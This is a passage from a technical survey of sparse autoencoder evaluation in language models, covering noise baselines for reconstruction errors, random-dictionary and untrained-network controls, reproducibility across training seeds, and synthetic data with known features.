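In two dimensions, suppose later layers respond only to the first direction, so that the KL divergence is half the squared error along it. Activations vary mostly along that direction too, with a variance of 9, against 1 along the second. The SAE's error has a squared length of 1, of which 0.9 lies along the first direction, so the KL divergence is 0.45. Three kinds of noise with the same average squared length lead to three verdicts:

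| Noise | Squared length along the first direction | KL divergence | SAE's damage relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.8 times |
| Spread like the activations | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.0 times |
| Entirely along the first direction | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.9 times |

The SAE is the same in every row. Whether its errors seem pathological, ordinary or slightly mild depends only on the comparison.

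The same reasoning could account for Gurnee's figures. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. If the model responded equally to $m$ of them and ignored the others, isotropic noise would have a share $m/768$ of its squared length in those $m$ dimensions. An error of the same size lying wholly within them would do $768/m$ times as much damage. An $m$ between about 170 and 350 would then give ratios of 2.2 to 4.5. Real sensitivity doesn't have such a sharp cutoff, but the calculation shows that a large ratio can arise without any strange property of SAEs.

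Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, also found uneven sensitivity in a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. They estimated how small changes in a middle layer affect the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts, and found that a few directions accounted for most of the effect. They warn that a direction with little average effect may still matter in particular contexts.

Small disturbances may also have almost no effect on a model's output. Stefan Heimersheim (2024), in *Interim research report*, rotated GPT-2's activations in random directions and found that the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When the starting activations were themselves random, there was no such plateau. One possible explanation is that the network corrects errors. If its features overlap, it needs to filter out small amounts of interference between them. A random change spreads over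 many features and may be too small in each one to affect the output, while an SAE's error may be concentrated on a few.

### Noise that resembles real activations

Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's test with two more realistic kinds of noise. For the first, they generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. (The covariance describes how much activations vary in each direction and how their entries vary together.) They took two of these vectors and used the difference between them as the direction of the noise:

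$$x_{\text{noise}} = x + \epsilon\,\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert}$$

For the second kind, $x_1$ and $x_2$ were real activations from other tokens. If activations are sums of features plus a constant offset, the offset cancels out in the difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$, leaving a sum of features, some with negative strengths.

Neither vector is the activation being tested. Heimersheim's earlier experiments moved each activation toward another one, along $x_1 - x$, which also subtracts part of the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions containing this subtraction changed the output more, on average, than directions without it. An SAE's error need not contain such a subtraction, so the older comparison was too harsh. Heimersheim later wrote in a note added to the earlier report that the subtraction could explain much of its finding that the output is especially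 sensitive to directions toward real activations.

With isotropic noise, Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's result. With either realistic kind of noise, the KL divergence was generally much closer to the SAE's. In layer 6, which they studied in most detail, SAEs with different L0 values did nearly the same damage as covariance-matched noise. In other layers, the SAEs sometimes did more damage than the noise and sometimes less. They don't know whether this variation comes from the noise, the SAEs or the layers themselves.

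The correction therefore removes the evidence that SAE errors are pathological in general, but they could still be harmful in some layers or on some tokens. Lee and Heimersheim compared mean KL divergences, and when they looked at individual tokens, even the difference between realistic and isotropic noise was less clear. The average could be ordinary even if some tokens have the very bad reconstructions that Gurnee found.

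Other evidence from GPT-2 also suggests that reconstructions are mostly realistic. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moved activations step by step toward a target and recorded where the model's response changed most steeply. On average this happened at step 41.1 when the target was a real activation, 41.5 when it was an SAE's reconstruction of one, and 52.5 when it was random. The small delay for reconstructions suggests that they lose some information.

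Covariance-matched noise also has a weakness, because massive activations can dominate the covariance. In GPT-2 with first positions included, matched noise would typically put over 90% of its squared length along PC1, so it may again disturb the model too little at later positions. Lee and Heimersheim's two kinds of noise gave similar results, so this probably didn't determine their conclusion. Even so, the covariance estimate should exclude first positions and special tokens, and the result should be checked using differences between real activations.

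### What a high or low ratio means

If an SAE does much more damage than realistic noise of the same size, its errors fall disproportionately on directions the model uses. Lowering the MSE may help less than expected unless it reduces the error in those directions. Lee and Heimersheim found that direction matters even among ordinary SAEs, since errors from sparser SAEs raised KL divergence more than errors of the same length from less sparse ones.

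But a high ratio doesn't prove that the dictionary is wrong. Suppose an SAE has learned exactly the right directions but gets some of their strengths slightly wrong. Its errors then lie along the model's own features, where the model is likely to be most sensitive, so they could easily do more damage than noise of the same size. An SAE with wrong directions could have the same ratio, so we need a different test to tell the two apart.

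A ratio near one means only that the errors do about as much harm as realistic noise of the same size, which can be a lot if the errors are large. An SAE that explains 50% of the variance could have a ratio of one and still ruin the model's predictions, so the ratio is useful only alongside the increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction.

A ratio well below one can have an undesirable cause. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end SAEs limit the damage from their large errors by using directions outside the space that activations normally occupy.

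### What the error contains

The noise test treats the error as a single vector. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure inside it. They used linear regression to try to predict the errors of public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B from the activations. One regression predicted the whole error vector and another its squared length. They fitted both on 150,000 activations and tested them on 97,000 others.

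The activation predicted about half of the variance in the error vector, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. It predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, and over 90% in many cases. Neither regression would work if the errors were pure noise. Shrinkage alone doesn't explain the results either, because it would make the error a fixed fraction of the activation, giving the predicted errors a cosine similarity near 1 with the activation. The measured similarity was only about 0.5.

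Missing latents are a more likely cause. Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has no latent for the second. The activation $(3, 2)$ becomes $(3, 0)$, and the error is $(0, 2)$. A matrix that keeps the second number and deletes the first predicts this error perfectly on every token. If the SAE instead activates the wrong latents on some tokens, the error depends on which latents it activates, so no single matrix can predict the error.

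*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that for the first result, Engels and colleagues averaged the regression score over the error vector's coordinates. With a score of 50%, nearly all of the error could therefore be linearly predictable for some tokens and very little for others, rather than half for every token.

Engels and colleagues also found that larger SAEs tend to reconstruct the same tokens poorly as smaller ones do. A small SAE's squared error on each token, multiplied by a constant, predicted a larger SAE's error well, though less well as the difference in size grew. As dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank. The remaining, nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers they studied most closely. Extra latents apparently capture missing features but don't reduce this nonlinear error.

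They suspect that much of the nonlinear part consists of mistakes the SAE itself introduces. To check, they built artificial activations from an SAE's own latents and added known amounts of noise to the reconstructions. Their estimate of the introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the added noise. They also trained new SAEs on each part of a real SAE's error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, so the nonlinear part may also contain some features.

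A slower search for the best active latents in the same dictionary lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

Later work supports the idea that missing features account for some of the linear part of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained only on clinical text with Google's general-purpose SAEs for Gemma-2-9B. The clinical SAEs had smaller errors, and those errors were less predictable from the activation. A general-purpose SAE has to cover many subjects, so it leaves out more of the features specific to any one of them.

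Training can also leave a feature in the error indefinitely, under conditions derived in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026). If a missing feature varies widely while the existing latents are off, no small adjustment to those latents can absorb it, so training leaves them unchanged. SAEs trained on web text violated the paper's conditions when tested on code, which suggests that their errors on code contain patterns that further training on code could remove.

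### What the model loses with the error

Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstructions separately and spliced the results into Gemma-2-9B. Each part recovered loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more for its size. So researchers can't dismiss the nonlinear part as noise that later layers ignore.

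The survey also describes experiments by Marks and colleagues on circuits that keep each SAE's error as a separate node. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model, while removing the errors for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. Gurnee's ratios were also lower for attention outputs. However, the circuit experiments did not compare the errors with noise of the same size, so they show only that the errors matter, not that they do more damage than such noise would.

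Errors carry useful information in vision models too. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) passed SAE reconstructions to PatchCore, a program that uses a vision model's activations to find defects in images. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a defective example ranks above a normal one, where guessing gives 0.5. The average AUROC over 40 categories was 0.872 with the original activations and 0.837 with the reconstructions. Leaving out the error removed about a tenth of the detector's advantage over guessing.

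A result in *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) seems to point the other way. They trained an SAE on activations from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, choosing for each token the layer whose activation was estimated from gradients to contribute most to predicting the next token. With 64 active latents, splicing in its reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.20 nats, while an ordinary TopK SAE's reconstruction raised it by 0.10. They argue that their SAE removed parts of the activation at right angles to the direction that matters for the prediction.

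However, the method uses the true next token to choose which layer to splice, in both training and testing. Some of the gain may come from this, even though, as Zeng and colleagues point out, the activation itself depends only on earlier text. A lower loss also doesn't show that the reconstruction is faithful. A spliced model that predicts text 0.20 nats better than the original must be making different predictions, so its KL divergence from the original can't be zero.

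## Comparing with random dictionaries, untrained networks and second runs

The noise test examines what an SAE leaves out of its reconstructions. The SAE's latents also need a random control, because an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well using directions unrelated to the model. Researchers have built such controls by fixing part of an SAE at random values, training an SAE on a network with random weights, and training the same SAE twice from different random starts. Ordinary SAEs reconstruct clearly better than SAEs with fixed random directions, but the two differ much less clearly on the usual tests of readability and usefulness. Two ordinary SAEs can also reconstruct about equally well yet have mostly different latents.

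### Why a large random dictionary scores well

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers and the dictionary has eight directions, spaced evenly around a circle. Every activation is within 22.5 degrees of one of them, so a single latent with the right strength explains at least 85% of the activation's squared length (the squared cosine of 22.5 degrees). With sixteen directions, the figure is at least 96%. The score is high because there are many directions to choose from, even though none of them were fitted to data.

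Activations in a language model have thousands of numbers, so the nearest direction is never that close, but an SAE can add many latents together. Suppose it picks the best latent, subtracts that latent's contribution, picks the best latent for what remains, and so on. In $n$ dimensions, the cosine between an activation and the best of $m$ random directions is about $\sqrt{2 \ln m / n}$. Each step removes the square of that cosine from the remaining squared length, so the share left after $k$ steps is roughly

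$$\left(1 - \frac{2 \ln m}{n}\right)^k$$

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with $n = 2{,}304$, $m = 73{,}728$ and $k = 160$. Each step then removes about 1% of the remaining variance, so 160 steps leave 21%, and a random dictionary should explain about 79%. The formula slightly overstates the best cosine, and a more exact value gives 73%, so the answer is between 70% and 80%. If the SAE had to use the same 160 random directions for every token, it would explain only about 7% of evenly spread activations.

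The estimate assumes that the centred activations and the dictionary's directions are both spread evenly over all directions, and that the SAE picks its latents one at a time, each with the best possible strength. *Sparse Regression Codes* (2019), a monograph on compressing data with random dictionaries, derives the same progress per step. *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression* (Venkataramanan, Sarkar and Tatikonda, 2012) proved that a step-by-step method of this kind reaches the lowest possible error on independent Gaussian data for a given number of bits. So random directions are as good as any others when the data have no structure to find. The paper also showed that the method does equally well on a broad class of other data with the same variance, which suggests that the assumption of evenly spread activations is not the critical one.

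The assumption about how the SAE selects latents probably matters more. The encoder selects them all in a single pass, so it can't adjust each selection for what the others cover. A real SAE with random directions should therefore do worse than the estimate.

### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained such SAEs on real activations. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

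- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions stay at their random starting values. Training can change when a latent fires and how strongly, but not what it adds to the reconstruction.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. After every training step, the procedure pulls back any direction that has moved too far.
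- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, so chance largely decides which tokens activate a latent. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions.

The random values came either from a uniform distribution over all directions or from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. The main experiments used ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Each SAE had 32 times as many latents as activation dimensions and was trained on 500 million tokens. The baselines used the same data in the same order as the ordinary SAEs.

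Besides variance explained, they measured probing accuracy, causal editing and readability. For probing, they picked the latent whose average strength differed most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trained a simple classifier on that latent alone. Guessing would be right half the time. For causal editing, they replaced some of the latent strengths for one word, such as "Paris", with those for another, such as "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language people speak there. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts unchanged. For readability, they used an automated interpretability test like the one described earlier.

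These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, matched covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, evenly spread | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
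| Frozen encoder, evenly spread | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Frozen encoder, matched covariance | 0.112 | 0.609 | 0.400 |

The evenly spread frozen decoder explains 43% of the variance, far below the 70 to 80% estimated for step-by-step selection. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder in such an SAE mainly learns to select useful combinations from a rich set of random directions, but they don't claim to have confirmed this. The formula still predicts the difference between models fairly well. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, which lowers the estimate to 60%, and the measured figure is also lower, at 27%.

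The latents of the trained BatchTopK SAE and its soft-frozen version were about equally readable, with average scores of 0.90 and 0.88 on a test where guessing scores 0.5. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. Some baseline latents seemed to represent quite abstract things, such as words for kindness and other good qualities in people. These scores come from 200 latents in a single run of each SAE, so small differences between them mean little.

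Korznikov and colleagues also spliced the reconstructions into the model. They found that the soft-frozen decoder did about as well as a fully trained ReLU SAE, and sometimes better, and they describe the extra damage from the frozen decoder and frozen encoder as modest. That damage may be larger than "modest" suggests, because they followed SAEBench in scoring the loss relative to zero ablation, which can make serious damage look small.

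### Do the baselines match trained SAEs?

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs on all four measures, which is hard to accept for reconstruction. The frozen decoders in the table leave 43% and 57% of the variance unexplained, against 15% for the trained SAE, so their squared error is about three to four times as large. Even the soft-frozen decoder has 45% more squared error than the trained SAE.

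The other headline comparisons in the paper's abstract each use the baseline that did best on that test, and no single baseline comes close on both. For probing, the abstract compares a frozen decoder's score of 0.69 with 0.72, but the frozen decoder reaches only 0.55 on editing. For editing, it compares 0.73 with 0.72. The 0.73 comes from a soft-frozen decoder, which reaches only 0.66 on probing.

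The paper's own significance tests support the same conclusion. They include 30 comparisons for each measure, covering both kinds of random values, two SAE designs and three layers. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30, and were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. If there were no real differences, we would expect only one or two of 30 tests to be significant at the 5% level. With only three seeds, the tests could also easily miss a real difference, so the nine probing and ten editing comparisons without a significant result are weak evidence that the baselines are equally good.

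Some baselines appear to match trained SAEs at editing because an edit that changes nothing should still score about 0.5, since it leaves all the other facts alone. One frozen decoder SAE for Llama explained none of the variance and probed no better than guessing, yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same design. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE, trained or not, scores between 0.49 and 0.51 because none of them can edit the model well. Only the results from layer 12 are informative, and there the soft-frozen decoder is the only baseline that scores about as well as the trained SAEs.

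But the soft-frozen decoder is only partly random. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction, a cosine limit of 0.8 allows the direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v$$

where $v$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $v$ freely, and its contribution is three quarters as long as the random part. In 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.09 with any given feature. A soft-frozen latent can reach 0.6 or more by pointing $v$ at the feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any latent is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, but it doesn't rule out one that leans strongly toward it.

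They also trained soft-frozen SAEs with stricter limits, which partly answers this objection. The last row below allows no movement. It is the evenly spread frozen decoder from the previous table.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Length of the free part | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
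| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Probing scores hardly change as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95, and editing scores fall only slightly, even though the free part shrinks by half. This supports the view that neither test depends much on precise directions. But removing the rest of the free part lowers variance explained from 0.691 to 0.430 and the editing score from 0.681 to 0.562. A learned part with a length of just 0.31 evidently matters a lot to both, so the success of soft-frozen SAEs is not evidence that random directions are enough.

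The fully frozen decoder shows that readability and probing scores are poor evidence about a latent's direction. Both scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and this baseline still trains the encoder. A latent could fire on the right tokens and still add a meaningless vector to the reconstruction. A large dictionary also raises probing scores, because among tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

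A stricter test can separate learned latents from random directions even when another test does not. *SAE-Audit* (2026) applies an SAE to descriptions of clinical trials. For each attribute of a trial, it picks the latent that best detects the attribute in half of the trials and measures that latent's F1 on the other half. F1 is high only if the latent fires on most trials with the attribute and on few others. SAE latents averaged 0.399, random directions 0.221 and neurons 0.137. The SAE had 58 attributes with an F1 above 0.5, while the random directions had 19. On the same data, a classifier that predicted whether a trial would be completed was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate with SAE latents than with a random dictionary, and the margin of error included zero.

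Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. Their evidence for that narrower point is good, since an SAE can reach a readability score of 0.88 without freely learned directions. They have not tried the baselines on transcoders. Other researchers have begun to include similar controls. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), for example, trains five SAEs with random decoders alongside its five ordinary ones.

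### SAEs trained on untrained networks

Another control trains the SAE as usual, but on a language model with random weights. That model has learned nothing, so the SAE can't find any learned features in it. If the SAE gets the same scores as one for a trained model, those scores are not evidence of learned features.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on activations from five versions of each model:

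- the ordinary trained model;
- a model whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place (an embedding is the vector that represents a token when it enters the model);
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which they kept the trained weights but gave every token a fresh random vector each time it occurred.

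For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had a language model describe them. They then showed the model passages with marked words and asked it to pick out those in which the marked words had actually activated the latent. In the larger models, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Variance explained and the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions were also broadly similar for trained and random networks, though the control usually had a much lower variance explained. Training SAEs on ten times as many tokens gave similar results in the cases they tried.

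They also computed loss recovered, but point out that it is meaningless for a random network. Such a network predicts text very badly even with its original activations, so the SAE has no performance to preserve.

These results probably occur because a random network preserves information about tokens. A token such as "Tuesday" enters the network as the same vector every time, and each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it. The token's activations in later layers therefore stay similar to one another and different from those of other tokens. An SAE can give the token its own latent, and a latent that fires on a single word is about the easiest kind to describe. The control supports this explanation, because readability scores fell almost to chance when it kept all the trained weights and removed only the link between a token and its vector.

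Heap and colleagues give a simple mathematical version. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum $x = Dz$, where $D$ holds the directions and $z$ the strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The features point in new directions, but their strengths are unchanged and just as sparse, so an SAE has the same kind of structure to find. Random networks may also create some apparent sparsity. When artificial data was passed through a small random network, the outputs were almost as easy to reconstruct sparsely for Gaussian inputs as for inputs built from sparse features. This experiment doesn't show which effect dominates in a random transformer.

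Single tokens also account for much of what SAEs learn in trained models. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that residual stream activations closely resemble the activations for single tokens, and that SAEs reconstruct common tokens and short phrases with less error and fewer latents than rare ones. A high score for variance explained may partly reflect how well the SAE has memorised common word sequences.

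This explanation makes the result less strange. An SAE for a random network may describe that network correctly, since the network does keep tokens apart. But if an SAE for a trained model scores no higher, its score is no evidence that it has found anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues claim only that average readability scores fail to show that SAEs find something extra in trained models, and they leave open whether they do.

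They did find a measure that separates trained networks from random ones. For each latent, they added up its activations on each distinct token in its top examples, then calculated the entropy of those totals. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it was generally lower and did not rise. High entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction, though, because the control had high entropy in every layer.

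In some settings, readability scores also separate trained from random networks. They did so in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, and random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues cite an experiment on chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way most words are.

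Retraining the SAE separates trained from random networks more sharply. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained many SAEs, differing only in their seed, on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A large share of the latents reappeared in nearly every run on the trained model. That share was far smaller for the random copy, although its latents could still get high readability scores.

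### Reconstruction settles before the dictionary does

If an SAE finds a model's features, training it again should find the same ones. To check, researchers have to pair up the latents of two SAEs, since their order is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the latents one-to-one so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

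Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their latents. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30%. Larger dictionaries and more active latents lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had more overlap between runs than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

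Many of the unshared latents were readable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the second SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, fired on small groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might never have learned of the citation latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should regard an SAE as one useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

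Similarity between dictionaries also needs a random baseline. When each latent is compared with its best match, even two random dictionaries have a similarity of about $\sqrt{2 \ln m / n}$, by the same formula as before. For 32,768 latents in 768 dimensions, this is roughly 0.16. It is higher in smaller models, so a similarity of 0.3 could clearly indicate agreement in one model but be due to chance in another.

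In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a 2026 workshop paper, Liu tracked this similarity between runs during training. The model was a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113 and has 128-number activations. Reconstruction loss stopped improving by about epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the runs were no more similar than random dictionaries. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random value. Liu found the same delay in three Pythia models.

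Another 2026 workshop paper, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, describes SAEs whose reconstruction appeared to have converged while their similarity to each other was still within 1.5% of the random value. More training brought their directions closer together, but agreement in when the latents fire and what they do in the model took longer to improve.

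The amount of data has a similar effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The smaller runs nearly matched the largest one on loss recovered. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, after 5 million tokens only 2.2% of the latents passed the test for sharing that Paulo and Belrose used, and after 50 million tokens 28.9% did.

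Despite the low figure for 5 million tokens, the two dictionaries were related. Pairing latents by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of them, and partners had an average decoder cosine of 0.45, far above chance. But latents with that level of similarity can still represent very different things. In a ReLU SAE, Ghosh and colleagues found a latent for medical words paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

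An observation by Korznikov and colleagues may explain the delay. After 5% of training, one of their JumpReLU SAEs explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its directions were still close to their random starting values. Two SAEs at that stage would each resemble their own random start, so they would have little in common even though they would reconstruct almost as well as finished SAEs.

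### Latents that change and subspaces that recur

More training data doesn't remove all the disagreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable, 10% were unstable, and the rest were in between. With ten times as much training data, the unstable share fell only to about 8%, where it seemed to level off.

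The unstable latents mattered little for reconstruction. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off some stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their lower firing rate. Removing the stable latents reduced variance explained and worsened the model's predictions much more. Unstable latents were also more likely to respond to fragments of words, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. An SAE can therefore get a high, repeatable score from its stable latents, and that score gives almost no indication of whether its other latents are reproducible.

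In their comparison of SAE designs, the ones with the best reconstruction were often the less reproducible ones:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
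| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

A researcher who chose by variance explained would pick the TopK SAE with 80 active latents over the ReLU SAE, even though its share of unstable latents is about 40 times as large. This trade-off isn't fixed, since the JumpReLU SAE in the last row explains as much variance as that TopK SAE with a third of the unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from latents that had reappeared in many runs, and after a little more training these reconstructed nearly as well as ordinary ones. This method requires training several SAEs first, so the result doesn't show that a single run could produce such an SAE.

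They argue that the unstable latents are not just noise. Two runs may find the same region of activation space and divide it up differently. For example, suppose one run learns the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another learns

$$\left(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23\right),\quad \left(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23\right)$$

No latent in one run has a cosine above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so none count as matches. Yet both sets span the same three dimensions, and both reconstruct the activation $(3,3,3)$ exactly with strengths of 3, 3 and 3. The first run can also reconstruct an activation such as $(3,0,0)$ with one latent, but the second can't reconstruct it exactly, because it would need strengths of 2, −1 and 2, and an SAE can't use a negative strength. So the choice between the two sets is arbitrary only if the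 three latents usually fire together. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a theoretical paper on what different networks have in common, also places this arbitrary choice within groups of latents that are active together.

The GPT-2 results are consistent with this. The directions of unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than those of stable ones, and the unstable directions spanned roughly the same space from one run to the next. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on the others. Gerasimov and colleagues also reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which they confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but the latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

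Still, the region in GPT-2 is large. By the paper's measure, the unstable latents effectively span about 60% of the model's 768 dimensions, or more than 450. Knowing that two runs agree on a region that large tells us much less than knowing that they agree on one direction. The paper also says that its evidence doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

Recurring subspaces may be enough to find roughly where a model represents a certain kind of information, but they don't justify naming a single latent, or steering the model with it, if another SAE training run would divide the same subspace into different latents. In the special case of the dominant first principal component discussed earlier, the latents that change from run to run are also the ones that look most important.

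High agreement between runs can also mislead. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They think an earlier finding of matching latents in neighbouring layers probably depended on this. In Liu's experiment, restarting inactive latents during training raised the similarity between runs to 0.888 by epoch 10, but it then fell below the level of SAEs without restarts. Even lasting agreement between independent runs doesn't prove that the latents are correct. If an incorrect dictionary has the lower error, as in the cases Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found, every run may learn the same incorrect latents.

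## Testing on data whose true features are known

Checking directly whether a dictionary is correct requires activations with known features, and the only sure way to get these is to generate them artificially. In experiments on such data, the true dictionary has sometimes had a higher squared error than a wrong one, and some SAEs have explained about 70% of the variance while recovering less than a tenth of the features.

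### Building activations from chosen directions

The researcher first chooses a set of directions, each of length one, to serve as the true features. For every artificial activation, a random draw decides which features are present and how strong each one is. The activation is then the sum

$$x = \sum_i m_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $m_i$ is its strength, or zero if it is absent. The average number of features present is the true L0. An SAE trains on millions of these vectors without access to the directions behind them.

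Afterwards, the researcher compares the SAE's dictionary with the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues score each feature by its best cosine similarity with any latent:

$$\text{recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j)$$

A score of 1 means that some latent points exactly along the feature. One can average the scores or count the features that score above a threshold such as 0.8. The closest of 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with any given feature.

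One latent can be the best match for several features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is a stricter score that uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents with features one-to-one, then averages the cosine similarities of the pairs.

### How the true dictionary can lose

Suppose there are two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each of length one. Half of the inputs are $f_1$ and the other half are $f_1 + f_2$. The SAE has two latents and no offset, and only one latent may fire on each input.

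| Dictionary | Error on $f_1$ | Error on $f_1 + f_2$ | MSE | Best cosine with $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ (true) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $f_1$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

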